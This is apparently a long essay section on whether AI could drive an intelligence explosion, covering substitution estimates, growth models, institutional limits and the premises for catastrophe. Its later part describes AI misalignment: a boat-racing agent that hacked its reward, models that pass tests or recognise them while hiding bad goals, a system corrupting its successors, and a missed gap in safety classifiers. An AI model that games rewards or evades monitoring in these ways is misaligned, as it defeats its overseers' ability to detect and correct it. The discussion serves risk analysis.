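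Economists measure how easily labour and computing power can replace each other with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 2, companies use about 2 per cent more computing power per researcher when wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing power. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and extra labour can compensate for a shortage of chips. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one holds back the other. If σ is 0.5 and the two start out equally important, even infinitely many researchers could only double research output with computing power fixed.

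Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the choices of four developers: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. They took staff numbers from a business database, wages from financial statements and job advertisements, and the price of computing power from the cost of renting chips. They then measured how the amount of computing power per employee changed as wages rose relative to that price, using the equation

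ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/p) + constant,

where K is research computing power, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and p is the price of computing power.

Their first estimate of σ was 2.58, which would make labour and computing power strong substitutes. On this estimate, progress would speed up if λ were greater than β, as before.

The second model counts experiments instead of raw computing power. As the best AI models get larger, testing an idea at nearly full size takes more computation, so the same chips can run fewer such tests. With this change, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

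The estimates conflict because the two prices moved in opposite directions relative to wages. Raw computing power became much cheaper, and companies used much more of it per employee, as they would if it could replace labour. But models grew so quickly that the price of a nearly full-sized experiment rose faster than wages. Companies kept paying for these experiments instead of relying more on labour, which suggests that labour could not replace them.

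Neither estimate is reliable. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the cost of computing power differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58, which implies substitutes, to 0.89, which implies complements. The second model is about the number of full-sized experiments each company could run, but that number never changed in their data. They had no direct figures for research computing power in most years, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing power used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong.

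The middle case, where σ is exactly 1, also makes an explosion look less likely. If computing power and labour matter equally, labour's exponent is halved and the condition becomes λ/2 > β. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, r is then 1 + 0.35 − 0.5 = 0.85, down from 1.2 when computing power for experiments was left out. If σ is below 1, r can be above 1 only if ideas get easier to find as AI improves. Progress would then already speed up with a constant number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

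Smaller experiments might get around this bottleneck. If a test at a thousandth of full size is just as informative, the same chips can run a thousand times as many tests. But a fixed reduction in test size doesn't remove the bottleneck, because full-sized models keep growing and the small tests have to grow with them. AI would have to keep getting better at predicting the behaviour of large models from small ones. Chan and colleagues note that some predictions from very small models already work, but they consider the evidence on this bottleneck mixed.

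### What to measure

AI companies hold most of the missing data. According to Tadepalli, the most useful measurement would be how quickly the computation needed to run AI at a fixed level of performance is falling. Knowing this alone would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in his model, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove only 24 per cent. His sources put the annual efficiency gain anywhere from about 9 per cent to more than threefold. Companies could narrow this range by recording how much computation their newest models need to match the scores of older ones.

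To estimate the returns to research, outsiders would also need to know how each company divides its spending between people, experiments and AI researchers. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report this. Ord suggests that companies should report their generation times, especially for a model's initial training and later training on tasks with checkable answers. If the gains per generation stayed the same while the generation time fell from six months to two, progress would be three times as fast. It would then matter how much further the time could fall.

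Experiments could help resolve the conflict over σ. Whitfill and Wu plan randomized trials. These could, for instance, give some research teams extra computing power and others extra staff or AI assistance, then compare their results. Companies could also check how often improvements found in small models still work in large ones, and whether AI is getting better at predicting which ones will.

None of these measurements could prove that growth would be singular. Ord's conditions concern the whole future of the process, and a loop that is speeding up today may slow down later, or the reverse. The estimates of r are also too imprecise near the threshold, where a small change in r can change the equations' result from seven years to a century. The measurements would be much more useful for predicting the next ten doublings, where the current generation time and the supply of chips for experiments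 may matter more than what happens as A approaches infinity.

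## Fifth premise: the effects on society would be large

A few fast doublings could give an AI company more researchers than any institute has ever employed, but their work would still have to change other people's lives. The fifth premise is that machines this capable would change society on a very large scale. Few people deny this outright, partly because "large" can describe anything from the spread of electric light to the end of human government.

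### Three sizes of "large"

American living standards have risen by about 2 per cent a year since 1870, which multiplied income per person almost twentyfold in 150 years. Electricity, cars, antibiotics and computers all arrived in this period, and none of them changed the trend for long. A technology seems able to transform factories and homes while only sustaining the existing rate of growth. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to technologies of this kind. They call AI "normal" in a sense that also covers electricity and the internet.

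A sharp rise in economic growth would be a bigger change. World output now grows by about 3 per cent a year and doubles every 23 years. Economists who write about explosive growth usually mean something like 30 per cent a year, which would double output every 2.6 years. The closest precedent is the Industrial Revolution, which raised annual growth from a small fraction of 1 per cent to several per cent, though this took well over a century.

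The largest effect would be a loss of human control over the future. People could no longer decide what happened to them, even if they agreed on what they wanted. This wouldn't require fast growth, because machines could take control of a stagnant economy. Fast growth also wouldn't necessarily cause it, since an economy could double every three years while elected governments stayed in charge.

A Singularity requires a break in growth, a loss of control or some equally deep change. If AI turned out to be about as important as electricity, most people would call its effects large, but there would have been no Singularity.

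### When machines do the work

Economies usually grow slowly because they can build more machines but can't build more workers. In a common textbook formula, output is

Y = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3),

where K is the stock of machines and buildings and L is the amount of labour. Doubling K alone raises output by only 26 per cent, since 2^(1/3) is about 1.26. Doubling both K and L doubles it. If machines could do everything that workers do, building more of them would increase K and L together, and twice as many machines would produce twice as much.

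Growth would then depend on how quickly machines could pay for more machines. Some invented numbers show how this works:

1. A machine costs $50,000, including its share of buildings and power supply.
2. It does work worth $50,000 a year.
3. Its owner spends half of this on new machines, so each machine pays for half of another one every year.
4. A fifth of all machines wear out each year.
5. The number of machines therefore grows by 50 − 20 = 30 per cent a year, and output grows with it.

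If the same machine cost $100,000, growth would be only 5 per cent, and at $125,000 it would stop. AI software costs almost nothing to copy, but it needs computers, robots and power stations, which cost far more, and growth depends heavily on their price.

New ideas would speed growth up further. Toby Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer's finding that, over the last million years, the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. More people had more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food supported more people. This feedback loop stopped in the last two centuries, when richer families began to have fewer children. Machines could restart it, because their owners could always use extra output to build more machines.

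Growth of 30 per cent a year couldn't continue for long on one planet. Thirty years of it would multiply output about 2,600 times. If energy use rose in step, it would equal almost a third of the sunlight that hits the Earth. But even ten years would multiply output nearly fourteenfold.

### The work that is left

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, 2017) explains why automating most of an economy may not make it grow explosively. It relies on an effect William Baumol described in the 1960s. When one part of the economy becomes very productive, its products get cheap, and people spend a larger share of their income on everything else. Farming employed about 40 per cent of American workers in 1900. Farms have since become so productive that they employ fewer than 2 per cent, and another tenfold improvement in farming would add little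 to national income.

A small model shows the effect. Let M be the amount of work that machines do and H the amount that people do, both starting at 1. If a is the share of tasks that machines take over, output is

Y = 1/(a/M + (1 − a)/H).

This formula assumes that machine work and human work are poor substitutes for each other. The table shows what happens when machine work increases and human work stays the same.

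| Machine work (M) | Output, half of tasks automated | Share of spending on human work | Output, 90% of tasks automated | Share of spending on human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 1.8 | 91% | 5.3 | 53% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 99% | 9.2 | 92% |
| unlimited | 2 | nearly 100% | 10 | nearly 100% |

With half of the tasks automated, machines that do a hundred times as much work only about double output, and almost all spending goes to the tasks that people still do. Output could rise further if displaced workers can move to those tasks. Twice as many people would then be available for the remaining work, and output could rise at most fourfold instead of twofold. With 90 per cent of tasks automated, the limit would be 100-fold instead of tenfold.

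Aghion and his co-authors also show that growth can stay steady under continual automation. If machines take over a fixed share of the remaining tasks every year, the gains from automation and the drag from the tasks not yet automated can roughly balance. This may be why 150 years of automation have not changed the 2 per cent growth trend.

Their argument is strong against anyone who expects explosive growth from AI that does most jobs, but weaker against the singularity argument, whose machines match people at every intellectual task. Those machines would leave people only physical work, jobs that the law reserves for them, and jobs such as priest or footballer where customers want a person. Even if output has a limit, it could also grow very fast before reaching it. An economy that went from 1 to 10 in a decade would grow by about 26 per cent a year before it stalled, which would be a break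 with history.

### Low and high estimates

Among the lowest well-known estimates is one that Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, published in 2024. He calculated that AI would raise American productivity by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years. He started from a finding that AI could affect about 20 per cent of tasks, and assumed that companies would find it profitable to automate 23 per cent of those within the decade, or about 4.6 per cent of all tasks. With average cost savings of 14.4 per cent on each, the total is

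0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066.

Goldman Sachs had estimated a year earlier that generative AI could add 7 per cent to world output over a similar period. Its economists assumed that AI could eventually do as much as a quarter of current work. At the high end, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argued in 2023 that AI able to replace human labour broadly could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. They considered nine objections, including regulation and bottlenecks in production, and thought most would probably not be decisive. They called explosive growth plausible but said that high confidence in it was unwarranted.

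The high estimates come from assuming a workforce that can expand itself and invent better technology, which Acemoglu's calculation leaves out. A person can therefore accept his arithmetic for AI as a tool and the high estimates for AI as a replacement for workers. The estimates also differ in how much work they assume AI will do. Acemoglu's figures for this look too low now, because they describe the language models of 2023 and companies' incentives to use them, but raising them doesn't get anywhere near explosive growth. If AI halved the cost of half of all tasks, his formula would give a gain of 25 per cent over ten years, or about 2.3 per cent extra growth a year. This figure is rough because the formula is meant for small changes.

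Technology companies are betting on a productivity boom well above the low estimates. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, note that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025, and that forecasters expected them to spend roughly twice as much in 2026. These firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits rise to match, so Wachter and Wachter calculate how large a productivity boom would justify the investment. This is evidence of what companies expect, but they could be wrong, as many railway investors were.

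### The effect so far

The measured effect of AI on the American economy is small. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to compare the real economy with one in which the boom in data centres never happened. Spending on data centres and their equipment had reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 per cent of output. About 1.3 percentage points of that was above the earlier trend, but three-quarters of the extra spending went on imports. The remainder, which was produced at home, was only about 0.3 per cent of output, and in the model the boom raised GDP by roughly the same amount. When the accompanying rise in share prices is included, the estimated effect is to raise GDP by about 0.6 per cent and lower unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

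Furman calls this "just one model" and warns in *What If?* that it tends to show small responses. More importantly, his figures measure the effect of spending on AI, not of the work AI does. Data centres that nobody switched on would have raised GDP in the same way during construction. He believes AI has begun to raise productivity a little, but he calls the signs "debatable and not large" and leaves them out of the calculation.

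Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, find that AI's effects on productivity and jobs appear small so far, and that most firms use it lightly or not at all. They attribute the recent rise in productivity growth mainly to causes that predate generative AI. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson is more hopeful. He thinks productivity follows a J-curve, falling while companies learn to use a new technology and rising once they have reorganized around it, and that the United States has reached the rising part.

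The history of electricity makes a slow start less informative than it seems. The first public power stations opened in the 1880s, but the big gains in American factories came in the 1920s. Factories had been laid out around one large engine that drove every machine through belts. Electric motors made a different kind of factory possible, but only if manufacturers were willing to redesign, as Rinehart (2026) told the US Senate Banking Committee. We would therefore expect small effects today whether AI resembled electricity or was about to do much more. These small effects do rule out the idea that impressive AI changes the economy at once.

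### Can thinking replace experiments?

Kevin Kelly doubts that intelligence is what limits progress. He calls the belief that a superintelligence could solve most problems by thinking about them "thinkism." He argues on The Technium that nobody could learn how a cell ages by reading all the existing literature and thinking about it, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Nor could an AI study every past fission experiment and design a working fusion reactor in a day. In a 2008 post on the same subject, he added that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Computer simulations have the same limitation, because someone has to test them against real cells, and the processes in those cells take time.

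*Think Twice* (2013), a reply by the futurist Michael Anissimov, argues that people often fail to see what the evidence in front of them already implies. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, yet nobody is known to have flown one before 1783. Anissimov also argues that a better mind might need less evidence. In one study, half of the participants recognized Napoleon in a picture of 6 by 7 pixels, which contains about 168 bits of information.

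Anissimov also argues that experiments can go faster. Researchers could run each one more quickly or more efficiently, run many at once, or choose the most informative ones, so that a superintelligence might learn from ten what we learn from a thousand. His historical example is the Second World War, which he credits with radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers in six years. He gives the war too much credit, since Britain already had working radar stations and Germany had flown a jet before it began. But the war did show that money, staff and urgency can greatly speed up research.

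The protein-folding program AlphaFold gives some support to both men. Biologists used to spend months or years working out the shape of one protein, and AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million. It could do this because it had learned from about 170,000 shapes that biologists had determined by experiment.

Running experiments in parallel can produce more results in the same time, but it doesn't shorten each experiment. Suppose a new drug takes three years to design and seven to test. Instant design would cut the total only from ten years to seven. But if AI designed a thousand drugs and hospitals could test them all at once, a thousand might arrive in the seventh year. Kelly is right that the first year of superintelligence would probably not end ageing, but the following decade might still look nothing like an ordinary one, as Anissimov argues. Kelly expects discovery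 to speed up significantly, so his objection is mainly to an instant Singularity.

The objection is weakest for tasks that require little more than thinking. An AI system does not need laboratory equipment to prove a theorem, write software, break into a computer or persuade an official. Some of these abilities are more useful for taking control of a society than for curing its diseases.

### Institutions and the pace of change

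Even a successful experiment changes little until people act on the result. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on progress in AI itself. They still call advanced AI a transformative technology, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take the prospect of AI automating AI research seriously enough to test for it.

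Kapoor and colleagues take a position between two camps. Technological determinists, who include many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's fiercest critics, assume that a superintelligence will sweep aside laws, professions and habits. The other camp treats existing institutions as fixed and wants to adapt the technology to them. In medicine, for example, a determinist expects AI to cure nearly all diseases soon, and someone in the other camp replies that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are slow, but ask what would make them faster, for instance whether computer simulations could replace some tests and how regulators would have to change.

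The covid vaccines show that this is a sensible question, because institutions still set the pace of development but were able to speed it up a lot. A new vaccine normally takes about ten years. In 2020, regulators allowed companies to overlap stages of testing, governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and the first vaccines were ready in under a year.

Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI is as close to doing research as its test scores suggest, because of what they call a growing chasm between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their trials, AI agents wrote research papers that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. The team plans to repeat the test regularly with better models.

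This view explains better than any rival why the economic effects have been small so far, and it is probably right about hospitals, schools and courts. It is less convincing about organizations that can change without anyone else's permission. An AI company can reorganize its own research in weeks. A new firm that uses machines from the start has no old routines to replace, and its competitors may have to copy it or close. Armies under threat have adopted new weapons very quickly. Slow institutions also offer little protection against an AI system, or a person using one, that acts without waiting for permission.

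### From "large" to "catastrophic"

Suppose that the effects are very large. They could still be good, bad or mixed, and an argument for catastrophe needs further premises. If the cause is the AI systems themselves, it needs three:

1. Some highly capable systems have harmful or misdirected goals.
2. Those systems are able to act on their goals despite human opposition.
3. People fail to correct or stop them in time.

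An AI system can pursue the wrong goal without malice. In 2016 OpenAI trained an AI system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points instead of for finishing. The boat circled in a lagoon and kept hitting the same targets while catching fire and crashing into other boats, and it scored about 20 per cent more than human players. Developers today train models on far more complicated tasks, and they too can reward something slightly different from what they want. This is more worrying if a system pursues such a goal over long periods, because almost any long-term project is easier with more resources and without the risk of being switched off.

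A wrong goal isn't necessarily dangerous. A system whose only goal is to finish its current task has little reason to take over anything. The five premises concern what machines could do, not what goals they would have. A machine with any degree of intelligence might have good aims, bad aims or no aims beyond its instructions.

To act on dangerous goals, a system would also have to gain access to computers, money, weapons or cooperative people, and keep that access while others, with AI systems of their own, tried to take it away. People might fail to correct the system because nobody noticed the problem, because it behaved well whenever they tested it, or because its owner noticed the problem but kept running it to stay ahead of competitors.

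People could also cause a catastrophe without any of these machine failures. An obedient AI system could help someone who now lacks the skill to make a biological weapon, or help a small group take power. Leaders have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who might refuse their orders. When hardliners tried to seize control of the Soviet Union in August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. The more reliably machines obeyed one person, the more completely they would remove this check. In these cases, the argument requires that someone has the motive and the access, and that nobody else can stop them.

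Each of these sets of premises is a conjunction of the sort Kruel described, so either may be improbable as a whole. But they are alternatives, and solving one problem doesn't solve the other. A loss of control also isn't a catastrophe by definition, since machines might govern people kindly and competently. Many would still call that a catastrophe because people couldn't regain control if the kindness ended, but that is different from claiming that machines will kill everyone.

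### Why speed matters

None of these premises requires an intelligence explosion, but a fast one makes all of them more likely. One reason Ord gives is that self-improvement would probably speed up AI development more than it would speed up safety work or improve society's ability to understand what is happening. Another is that a single system with the wrong goals could deliberately corrupt every later system, since it would be helping to build them.

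The chance of correcting a mistake depends on how many new models come out before the fix is ready. Suppose developers need six months to find and repair a flaw in a model's goals. If they release a new model once a year, they can fix the flaw before the next one. If they release one every two months, three more will have come out by the time the repair is ready, each possibly built with help from the last. Ord adds that larger jumps between models would also mean fewer minor accidents to learn from, because the first system able to do serious harm might be able to do a great deal of it.

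Faster AI progress would help people with bad intentions because defence takes time. A hospital that needs a year to replace vulnerable software is safer when attackers' tools improve slowly. Faster progress would also widen the gap between rivals. A company with a three-month lead is barely ahead today, but if AI research went ten times as fast, that lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the current pace. The leader might then be able to do things that no rival or government could counter.

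Ord lists several possible restrictions, including monthly limits on how much AI abilities may increase and mandatory pauses when systems reach certain levels. These restrictions would be useful even to someone who doubts that machines will develop harmful goals, because they would also give voters, courts and competitors time to react.

### What reviewers say about present systems

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues in detail that the company's current models will not cause a catastrophe. It considers several ways they might, including misalignment, which means having goals or tendencies that their developers did not intend. The report denies or weakens all three premises about AI systems, arguing that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent most catastrophic harm. Anthropic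 is less confident about misalignment that affected everything a model did, and calls it only somewhat likely that safeguards would work in that case. It also admits that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

The overall rating for misalignment was "low", up from "very low" in the previous report, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

In October, METR reviewed this part of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.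 Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's three reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. In May, METR had reached a similar verdict about a different risk, that Claude Opus 4.6 might automate research and development. It agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately show this.

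So the reviewers consider today's models fairly safe mainly because the second premise, about the ability to act, is still false of them. This is reassuring about the models of July 2026, but it will stop being true as models improve, and METR's own measurements show them improving very quickly. Better evidence about models' goals would stay useful for longer, but nobody has a reliable way to get it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. When a model does well on an alignment test, it is hard to tell whether it has good goals or has only learned to pass such tests.

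Safeguards against misuse can also fail unnoticed. The same blog post reports that Anthropic took eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. Anthropic then raised its rating of the risk that its models would help someone make known chemical or biological weapons.

### The optimistic case

Optimists start from the same five premises. If machines can do the work of excellent scientists and anyone can copy them, many problems that now have too few researchers would have enough. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested that AI could produce 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years. About 60 million people die every year, most of them from disease, so if he is right, even a short delay would mean many more deaths.

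Faster growth could do as much to reduce poverty. A country with an average income of $2,000 would take about 116 years to reach $20,000 if that income grew at 2 per cent a year, but about 24 years at 10 per cent, which is still well short of explosive growth.

Like the pessimistic case, this one needs extra premises. The machines must do what people want, or at least remain open to correction, and people must not use them to seize power. Hospitals and regulators must be able to handle a flood of new treatments. The gains must also reach people who don't own machines. If a machine can do a job for $5 an hour, few employers will pay a person much more to do it, and wages could fall while output soared. A government could tax the owners and share the proceeds, but it would have to choose to do so.

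Optimists also respond to the problem of speed by arguing that if AI accelerates all research, it can accelerate safety research too, and that thousands of copies of a trustworthy model could monitor its successors. This could work well where people can check the results, for example when an AI system finds a security flaw and demonstrates it. It is riskier to rely on one model to judge whether another has good goals, because both may have the same hidden flaw.
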